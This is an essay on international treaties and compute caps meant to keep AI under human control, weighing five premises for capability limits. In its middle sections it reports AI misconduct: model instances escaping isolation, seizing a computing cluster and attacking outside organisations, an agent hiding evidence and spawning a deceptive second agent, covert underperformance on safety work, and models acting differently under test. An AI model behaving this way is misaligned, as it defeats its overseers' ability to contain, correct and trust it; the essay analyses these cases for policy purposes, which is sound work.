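# International oversight of AI research and limits on AI capabilities as means of keeping humans in control

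## Background on control, computing power and international limits

International limits on artificial intelligence (AI) are proposed agreements under which governments would cap how capable AI systems may become and place some AI research under a shared supervisory body. They are mainly meant to keep AI systems under human control, although supporters expect them to help with other dangers, such as criminal misuse and mass unemployment. The proposals borrow heavily from nuclear and chemical arms control. Most focus on the specialised computer chips that AI developers need, because software is much harder to track.

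### What it means to control an AI system

The people who operate an AI system control it when they can inspect what it is doing, correct it when it does something they did not intend, and stop it. Loss of control means that no human can reliably correct or stop a system that acts against its operators' intentions. A chatbot that gives wrong or rude answers does not meet that definition, since its developer can retrain it or switch it off.

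AI models are already difficult to inspect. An engineer can fix ordinary software by finding the faulty line of code and rewriting it, but current AI models have no such line, because their behaviour comes from hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, which an automated training process sets. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that nobody can say with any certainty why a model made a given choice, although researchers can sometimes find patterns in the weights that go with particular inputs or outputs. Nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give a model a chosen goal either, so operators correct it indirectly, by training it further and then testing whether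 its behaviour has changed.

Stopping a system is the easiest of the three for now, since it runs on computers that somebody can turn off, but it may become harder. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with advanced AI, cites the mathematician I. J. Good's warning that a machine smarter than humans might find ways to prevent a shutdown, including by manipulating people. It also raises the more mundane worry that people may come to rely on a system so heavily that they can no longer reset it.

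A capability limit is a rule that keeps AI systems below some level of ability. Regulators could set it directly, by testing what a model can do, or indirectly, by restricting what goes into training. Sotala and Yampolskiy class such regulation as a societal response, separate from the engineering work of confining a system from outside or building it so that its own goals are safe. A capability limit leaves the system's goals as they are, including any flaws, and is meant to keep it too weak to do much harm with them, whereas safe design is meant to keep the system doing what people want however capable it becomes. Treaty drafts usually treat the limit as a way to gain time for the design work, and whether it preserves control is disputed.

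### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a study of chips as a tool of regulation, lists three technical inputs to such a model: data, which the model learns from; algorithms, the procedures for learning from the data; and compute, the computing work that carries out those procedures. All three require skilled people.

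The main training run takes the most compute of any step in development. During this run, a language model processes a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and predicts what comes next at each point. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the next predictions slightly better. With enough repetitions, the model develops broad abilities that nobody programmed individually.

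Developers then adapt the model through post-training. They may train it on examples of good answers, or have people rate its answers and train it to produce more like the highly rated ones. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this stage typically needs much less compute than the main training run. A treaty rule that counts only the compute used in the main run will therefore miss abilities that developers add afterwards with little compute.

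Inference means running the finished model to produce answers or actions. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but popular models produce so many answers that inference uses most AI compute overall. Sastry and colleagues report that Amazon's cloud business once put the share at 90 per cent of its own workload. The same chips can often be used for training or inference, so an inspector cannot conclude from a busy data centre alone that a violation has occurred.

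Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute. The best-known example is the Transformer, a model design from 2017. Its inventors used roughly as much data and compute as researchers already had, but the design greatly increased what a given amount of compute could achieve. A fixed cap on compute therefore becomes less restrictive as methods improve.

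AI systems now do part of this research themselves. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. If the trend went far enough, it would lead to recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human work. Anthropic writes that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but that it could come before most institutions are ready and might raise the risk of humans losing control.

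### Why the proposals count chips

Compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is a single arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, while the speed of a chip is its FLOP per second. Both of the treaty drafts described below set a ceiling on training of 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). If all eight billion people on Earth each did one sum a second, day and night, they would take about four million years to do that many. A cluster of chips that performs 10²⁰ FLOP per second could do it in under three hours at full speed.

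Sastry and colleagues give several reasons why chips are well suited to regulation. Frontier training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, which is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity and space. Chips are also physical objects, so sellers can refuse to supply them, and inspectors can count them and calculate their computing power. Very few firms can make them. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC manufactures them on machines that only ASML produces.

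Unlike a chip, an algorithm can be sent to another country in seconds while the sender keeps a copy, and there is no unit for counting what was sent. Data and trained models are almost as easy to copy. Relying on chips is imprecise, however. Sastry and colleagues concede that training compute is only a rough proxy for a model's capabilities, and that some specialised systems achieve impressive results with far less compute than frontier models use.

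### From academic doubts to draft treaties

A cautious company or country could limit its own AI work without a treaty, but its rivals might carry on. Anthropic writes that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause because it would mainly change who leads. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimate that a pact between the two countries without wider enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. These are rough guesses, and the second depends on how fast others can obtain chips. The incentive to carry on is easier to establish. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies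 and one between two superpowers, constrained only by money and physical supplies.

The debate over joint restraint goes back to at least 2000, when Bill Joy, a prominent American computer scientist, called for people to give up the technologies that could lead to human-level AI. In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor John McGinnis (2010) argued that no such agreement could work. He wrote that states would not forgo a military advantage, and that if the United States did so alone, it would only strengthen the incentive for rogue nations to go ahead. He also argued that no one could check compliance, because a nuclear bomb requires substantial infrastructure, whereas AI research "can be done in a garage", by institutions no richer than colleges and along many different routes. McGinnis wanted the government to fund research into AI that would not endanger people, with panels of scientists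 choosing the projects.

The garage argument is now weaker for frontier training, which requires thousands of specialised chips, more than any garage holds. It remains stronger against limits on research into algorithms, where a good idea may need little equipment. The point about military advantage does not depend on hardware. Carl Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, wrote that societies might choose to restrict or slow AI to reduce the risk, but that the prospect of overwhelming military superiority could draw states into an arms race.

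In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on collaboration, when several projects are close to a winner-takes-all prize, each will be tempted to cut safety precautions to improve its chances. Collaboration should reduce that pressure, slow progress and spread the benefits more fairly. Bostrom considered a joint international project under extreme security, almost completely isolated from the world. He also saw a reason to begin collaborating early, while nobody yet knows who stands to gain most, though few people at that stage think the matter important enough to negotiate over.

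The same summary includes a reply from the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who objected that a secret international project makes less sense if building advanced AI is a long, incremental process. Brundage also argued that safety need not always come at the expense of performance, for instance where customers reward careful firms. Bostrom's argument was mostly about building AI jointly, whereas a ceiling on AI capabilities is a different kind of agreement that requires states to give up more.

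Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey shows that much of the later agenda was already under discussion by 2015. The most detailed regulatory proposal they found was Wilson's treaty, under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research had reached a "reasonable level of concern". If it had, states would have to regulate the research or temporarily prohibit it. The treaty also provided for monitoring and for oversight of scientific publications.

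Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey also covers ideas for regulating hardware. Berglas proposed outlawing the production of more powerful processors, but later changed his mind about whether that could work. Branwen observed that progress in chips depends on a few expensive, centralised factories, which makes them easy to regulate and hard to build in secret. Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation in general, mainly because they thought an arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes, but they could not say which form of regulation would work. They rejected abandoning the technology outright as unrealistic.

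*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is a complete draft treaty, with articles modelled partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would prohibit all AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, both civilian and military. Anyone developing or using a system between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they were following safety rules such as outside audits and risk assessments. Human-level AI and superintelligence would be illegal regardless of the compute they used. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds with a view to lowering them, because Miotti expected algorithmic progress to make it possible to build dangerous systems with less compute.

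Under this draft treaty, states would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate in good faith over independent inspections. The agency that is to enforce the treaty, change the thresholds and perhaps one day lift the ban would also be negotiated later. The ban covers possession and use as well as development. Read literally, it would have obliged governments to withdraw OpenAI's GPT-4, which was already on sale and in daily use in 2023 and which, by MIRI's account, had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

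MIRI's draft of November 2025 keeps the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP but applies it to new training, so people could keep using existing models. Its fifteen articles specify much that Miotti left open. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body under it would track chips and approve and monitor the larger permitted training runs. The draft also restricts some research, because MIRI expects that a cap on compute alone would gradually fail as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues believe the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but accept that the political will to do so does not exist. In 2010, McGinnis had cited MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, as considering it infeasible to abandon AI research.

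As of early December 2026, no binding international limit on AI exists. The United States and China have begun talks, and several leading developers have endorsed a slower pace.

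## Does limiting AI capability keep people in control?

Before a government gives up some of its own AI development, it needs a reason to think that a capability limit would keep people in control. The case for a limit rests on five premises:

1. The risk of losing control of an AI system rises with its capability.
2. Developers cannot now show that they could control systems above some level of capability.
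3. A limit can hold long enough to matter.
4. People will use the time gained to solve the problem.
5. The limit does less harm than it prevents.

The case for a limit holds only if all five claims are true. Someone who thought each was 80 per cent likely, and treated them as independent, would give the case only about a one-in-three chance of being right. A limit could still be justified, since governments often pay to guard against disasters they think unlikely. But a person can take the danger seriously and still oppose a limit.

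Keeping people in control can mean that a system's operators can still correct and stop it, or that voters, courts and legislatures can decide what the operators may do with it. Premises 1 to 4 are about operators. The public is involved mainly in premise 5, because a limit could leave every AI system easy to switch off but let only a few officials decide whether to do so.

### Premise 1: the risk rises with capability

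To escape its operators, an AI system would have to deceive them, break into other computers or copy itself somewhere they cannot reach, all of which take skill. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point at a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026. He compared a person overseeing a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

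The main speaker, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals are in charge and anyone who tried to stop them, even the American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down.

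Besides that one expert's judgements, there is evidence from an incident that Fist and Khan, analysts at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, described in a 2026 essay. OpenAI had meant to isolate several instances of its unreleased models during training and internal testing, but the instances found ways to message each other. They exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages, shared software flaws they had found, and took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters. In July they used the cluster to attack outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

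Amodei, who runs Anthropic, notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months, a group of agents with the same inclinations and greater skill could take over computers across the entire internet. That is a forecast, but the incident supports its premise, because models without those hacking skills could have had the same inclinations and never got out.

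In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that more capable AI need not be more dangerous. They expect AI to be as transformative as electricity and about as slow to spread. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People, they argue, can control how much power AI systems get. Firms try a system on minor work before they trust it with anything important. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

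On this view, slow adoption also leaves time to adapt. Electricity did little for factories' productivity for nearly forty years, until owners rebuilt them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, and they expect people to use it to develop controls of a kind engineers already know, such as continuous monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and rules that give each program only the access its task requires.

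This is a good reason to doubt that a more capable model will soon be running the economy. It is a weaker answer to the OpenAI incident, in which the models took over a cluster that nobody had given them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, themselves point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They mean human attackers, but the same is true of a system that breaks out of a laboratory. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control will be enough without alignment.

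How soon the risk becomes serious depends partly on recursive self-improvement. Fist and Khan report that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months. They also cite a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032.

Sceptics reply that automating tasks need not set off an intelligence explosion. Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, partly because new ideas get harder to find. Narayanan, in a note of September 2026, expects people to keep doing the work that falls between well-defined tasks, and thinks this bottleneck is essential for people to stay in control. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says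 in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that Anthropic's figures on AI-written code show a helpful technology rather than "a great leap".

Most of this is an argument about speed. Naam still expects very rapid progress and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by mid-November a METR report had many people rethinking their timelines, although many sceptics remained. Williams (2026) observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that each claim about imminent superintelligence combines a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast. Premise 1 depends only on the direction, so if the sceptics are right about the speed, it still stands, but the case for acting this year is weaker.

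### Premise 2: developers cannot show that they would have control

Operators can correct a model only through further training and testing, and both are unreliable. Training rewards a model for answers that score well, and Hinton and Christiano warned in Toronto that a model can learn to get high scores without acquiring the goals its developers intended. Tests will not reveal this if the model behaves better during them. Christiano said that AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

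Several cases from 2026 support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November, reports that another of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Christiano described a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Field reports that when the code's maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable.

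The main objection to premise 2 is that people found out about all of these failures. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems to catch it. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model fits their account. The company paused access, built new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole task, and then restored limited access.

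That method works only if people notice a failure and survive it. Christiano told Patel that developers' ways of assessing risk are probably too immature to show when things are starting to go wrong. He doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence. He also expects a shutdown to be harder by then, because a capable system could recruit human allies and the public might not know whether to blame AI, a technology company or the government itself.

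The evidence favours premise 2's literal claim that nobody can yet show control over much more capable systems. How much risk follows from this is a harder question, and experts disagree widely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that asked researchers at leading AI conferences to suppose that AI had come to outperform people at every task. Of those who responded, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and Amodei at between 10 and 25 per cent. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance reason enough to stop.

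Narayanan and Kapoor reject this use of probabilities. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so the figures are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the matter. But developers learn about more capable models mostly by building them, which may itself increase the risk, while observing an asteroid does not bring it closer.

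Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the experts to reach agreement. They want governments to prefer measures that would help no matter which experts turn out to be right, such as incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. A strict capability limit is not such a measure, because most of its disadvantages apply whether or not the danger is real.

### Premise 3: a limit can hold long enough

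Supporters disagree about how long a delay is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades. They write that a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk but might also be too short.

A limit lasting a year or two looks technically feasible, since inspectors can count the chips that frontier training needs. Scher and colleagues add that enforcing a limit is easiest before anyone has trained a dangerous model. After that, running the model may be enough to cause a catastrophe, so inspectors would also have to control inference.

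A cap on compute becomes less effective the longer it lasts. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes ten times the permitted compute today would fit under the cap in a little over two years. In ten years, it would need about one sixty-thousandth of the original compute. Progress can also come in jumps. The Transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, according to the same research. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research too, but research is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

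Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that even controls on hardware will work. Nuclear controls were enforceable to some extent because building a bomb requires enriched uranium, and that requirement is hard to get around. They see no such bottleneck in AI, where the core techniques are well known and rivals can match the most advanced models within months. The point about rivals matters less under a global cap, which would stop followers at the same level as leaders. They also worry that a policy relying on a single chokepoint fails once somebody finds a way around it, and this objection applies fully to a global cap.

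Theft could also undo a limit. Christiano wants laboratories to pause further work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while an American laboratory was still developing it, and the laboratory could then no longer slow down, even if it saw its own models going wrong. Premise 3 is therefore plausible over Amodei's year or two but doubtful over decades, unless the limit also covers research and security.

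### Premise 4: people will use the time well

Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have done much with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in instructive ways, and he expects researchers to learn a great deal from them.

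The same reasoning can count against Amodei. If the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about those of 2026, then today's models may be too weak for researchers to learn much about superintelligence, and a limit would keep them from the systems they most need to study. Amodei could reply that researchers can now study deception and cheating in models, which they could not do in 2023. No one knows how far the lessons would apply to much more capable systems.

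Some developers hope that AI will do the alignment research itself, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues think it irresponsible to rely on this. The first systems able to do such research may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. No one can yet be confident, either, that the early systems would be trying to help.

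A limit does not oblige anybody to do safety work either. A company that cannot train a bigger model may put its staff to work on selling the current one. Fist and Khan therefore want any slowdown to include incentives to move people and chips out of the riskiest research and into safer uses. They suggest developing better ways to control models, fixing flaws in widely used software, and making wider use of existing AI. Governments can write such funding and duties into an agreement, so whether premise 4 holds depends partly on the drafting, though no agreement can guarantee that the research will find a solution.

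### Premise 5: the limit does less harm than it prevents

A pause could do harm by letting compute build up and then ending in a sudden jump in capability. Suppose a treaty caps the size of training runs while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving their methods. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year (a figure chosen for illustration) and methods became three times as efficient each year, then after four years developers would have 16 times the chips and 81 times the efficiency, equivalent to about 1,300 times the original compute. When the limit lapsed, or one party broke it, somebody could put much of that into a single model. Without the pause, developers would have reached the same capability through a series of intermediate models, and could have learned from the failures of each.

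Kapoor and Narayanan have a related worry about relying mainly on restriction. If a breakthrough made training cheap, they write, the damage would be greater "when the dam eventually breaks", especially if society had not strengthened its defences by then.

The jump after a pause would not bring powerful AI any sooner than unrestrained development would have. But the world would lose practice with the models in between, so the pause is worth it only if the safety work done meanwhile is worth more than that practice. The size of the jump also depends on the rules. Under MIRI's draft, methods would improve more slowly, but existing chips would keep running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that this could allow a quick breakout, whereas a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments had dismantled the chips and their supply chain. Under Amodei's plan, developers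 would keep training models but take the time to align and safeguard them, so the jump would be smaller.

If AI would have saved lives, delaying it also means that more people die. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, expects slower progress, because new treatments need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of people, and because society will need decades to make full use even of today's models. If he is right, a cap on frontier models would delay fewer cures than Amodei's forecast implies. The normal-technology view therefore implies that one harm of such limits is smaller, although its proponents oppose them.

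Fist and Khan likewise argue that limiting automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, if people and chips move to other fields and to applied tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Scher and colleagues accept, however, that their agreement would mean giving up useful capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders need powerful AI to find weaknesses in their own systems, and that restrictions could leave them behind attackers who ignored the rules.

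### Who controls the enforcers?

A body with the power to stop anyone on Earth from building advanced AI might become unaccountable. Kapoor and Narayanan expect its powers to grow. They argue that governments would need to license models and restrict open-weight ones to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and might soon be deciding what AI research people could share. The next powerful technology would prompt the same demands. They recall that the US government once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

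Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training runs and the tracking of researchers. They would reduce the danger by defining the powers narrowly, sharing control among several countries and requiring openness. But they mainly argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever first built a superintelligence that obeyed orders might gain unrivalled economic and military power, and they expect perhaps one to ten people to control it. A milder form of this imbalance already exists. Fist and Khan note that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and that faster progress could widen the gap.

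This reply depends on premise 1. People who expect superintelligence would see the enforcing body as preventing a greater concentration of power than it creates, but people who expect AI to be a normal technology see no such concentration to prevent, so they would consider the body's new powers mostly a loss.

Control by operators and control by the public can also conflict. If governments confine advanced AI to a few licensed laboratories, inspectors can watch it and switch it off more easily, but fewer people decide what it does. If developers release open-weight models, more people share that power, but nobody can recall downloaded copies. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour open models, admit that this policy could help unleash an uncontrollable superintelligence if they are wrong about the technology. Obedient systems can also threaten the public. Narayanan said in his 2026 talk that AI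 owning and running companies would be catastrophic for democratic governance even if alignment had succeeded.

Amodei writes that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that a slower pace would give it time to deliberate. But more time does not by itself give people a say. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China would at first govern jointly, so people in other countries could be safe from a runaway system and still have no say in how long the limit lasted or who could use the AI it allowed.

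## Choosing what to limit

Governments that agreed to limit AI would still have to decide what to limit. They could cap the compute used to build a model, the model's abilities, or how quickly each generation of models follows the last. They could also ban certain designs or uses. Three useful tests for comparing these options are how closely each one tracks danger, how easily outsiders can check it, and how much harmless work it would block, and no option does well on all three.

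### Training compute and chip clusters

Training compute is relatively easy to check, for the same reasons that chips are convenient to regulate. A regulator can also know about it in advance, because a developer has to plan a large training run and reserve the chips for it. A cap on training compute can therefore prevent a dangerous model from being created, whereas a test can only examine a model that is already at least partly trained.

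Compute is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is, and it becomes less reliable over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher level than before (the performance effect). A compute cap also applies regardless of a model's purpose, so it would block a very large model for forecasting the weather but might permit a small one trained for hacking.

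A cap on single training runs doesn't cover the compute that developers also use for experiments and, increasingly, for AI agents that do research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* therefore proposes a hard cap on total research and development compute, a progressive tax below that cap, and a limit on individual runs as a backstop. The hard cap is for dangers that might arrive suddenly, such as misalignment, and the tax is for harms that grow gradually and give society time to adapt.

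Limiting compute could slow AI progress substantially. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of the research compute would advance about six times more slowly once AI was driving its research, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8 times. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But that model assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, so it excludes runaway improvement through software alone. A compute cap would be least effective against that kind of improvement, and the model's result is little evidence that a cap would slow it.

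Regulators could instead control how companies divide their compute. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use at least 70 per cent to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities. Companies would keep earning money from existing models. Regulators would not have to decide which research is really about safety, because a company that counted capability research towards the published share would be giving the results to its competitors.

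Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, calls all such rules input limits. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), he says they are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they also seem fairly easy to game. The AI Futures Project describes one way a company could do this, by selling computing time to a customer, having the customer generate training data, and buying the data back. To prevent this, the project would make companies promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Auditors would then have to check where the training data came from as well as what the chips were doing, and the rule would lose much of its simplicity.

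A limit on chip clusters or data centres is cruder still. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres they may build, on the grounds that recursive self-improvement depends on huge additions of capacity. Outsiders could check such a limit fairly well, but it would apply equally to a data centre that answers schoolchildren's questions and one that trains a dangerous model. A limit on cluster size also restricts how fast a developer can compute, but not the total amount of computation. A developer whose cluster performs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second could still reach the treaty drafts' ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 116 days.

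### Measured capabilities

Regulators could test for the abilities they are worried about, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, breaking into a well-defended network, or doing the work of an AI researcher. If a model scored above an agreed level, the developer would have to stop training or using it until the safeguards were good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes such a rule among five principles for American legislation. It would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

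A good test tracks danger more closely than compute does, and it would not restrict the weather model. Its main disadvantage is that evaluators find a dangerous ability only after the model exists and somebody could steal it. By then the model may also have caused trouble, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out during training and internal testing. Evaluators could reduce this risk by testing at intervals during training.

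A harder problem is that a model may score low on a test even though it can do the task. A company that wanted to avoid a stop could train its model to do badly on the relevant tests, and a model might also underperform without anyone at the company intending it. This is a practical concern because, as the previous section described, models can already recognise tests, and one OpenAI model did worse work on safety research without reporting it.

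The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably catch a company that trained its model to underperform on tests of AI research skill. They could train the model a little more on AI research tasks and see whether its score jumped, since training should bring out a hidden skill much faster than it could teach a new one. They could also have AI auditors search the company's research records for any training in underperformance. Both methods require far more access than an ordinary customer has, and the extra training might fail if a capable model also held back during it.

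Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Even tests run honestly go out of date, because once every new model passes, the results no longer show how far each one exceeds the threshold.

The AI Futures Project would eventually like to limit risk itself. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. Unlike a compute cap, this would reward a company for choosing a safer design. In the project's worked example, a limit averaging about 1 per cent per company per month lowers the overall chance of an AI takeover from 75 to around 40 per cent, which is still very high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic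 failure per flight hour. The estimates would also rest on judgement, so a government could use them to punish a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to prove bias.

### Kinds of system

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants to limit AI systems that combine autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing tasks well). AlphaFold is highly intelligent in his sense, but it only predicts protein structures and does not act on its own. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. People have all three properties, and Aguirre argues that a machine strong in all three could replace them altogether. He would therefore regulate systems more strictly the more of these properties they combine, and would not build systems strong in all three until people know how to control them.

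Limiting generality and autonomy addresses the risk of losing control well, because a narrow or closely supervised system has fewer ways to escape its operators. It addresses misuse less well, since a narrow tool for designing viruses could still be extremely dangerous. Compliance is also difficult to check, because autonomy depends partly on how people use a model. A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to software tools and feeding the results of each action back to it, so inspectors would have to monitor what users build around a model as well as the model itself. Companies already sell general-purpose agents, and a strict version of the rule would remove products that many people use.

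In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a design meant to avoid agency altogether. One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would report how uncertain their results were. The system would have no goals of its own, and so no reason to resist a shutdown. It could help scientists and supervise AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was too high.

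A system that only gives advice can easily be made into an agent if its advice is good enough. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal and have a simple program carry out each answer. A treaty that permitted only non-agentic systems would therefore also need rules about connecting them to programs that act on their answers. Inspectors would also have trouble telling a system that has no goals from one that has goals but only answers questions, because nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights.

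### Prohibited uses and behaviours

Another approach is to ban particular uses of AI and particular actions by AI systems, rather than limit the technology itself. In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026.

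The campaign's examples include bans on uses, such as giving AI command of nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance, and bans on behaviours, such as an AI system copying itself without permission. A ban on uses restricts what people do with AI, so it would not cover the attack that OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face without being asked. A ban on behaviours would cover it, but developers can promise to comply only if they can guarantee what their models will do, and no developer can do that for much more capable systems. Regulators would then have to either punish violations afterwards, which is too late for a system that nobody can stop, or forbid any model whose developer could not give the guarantee, which would amount to a capability limit.

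Red lines appeal to governments because they block almost no harmless work. But compliance is hard to verify when the banned activity would take place in secret, as most military uses would.

### How much AI research AI already does

A limit on the rate of progress is aimed mainly at recursive self-improvement, so the case for it depends on how much AI contributes to AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Of the tasks the company gave its agents, they completed 23 per cent without human help in March and 46 per cent by October. Success rates varied widely between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference.

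In an earlier report with the same title, from September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

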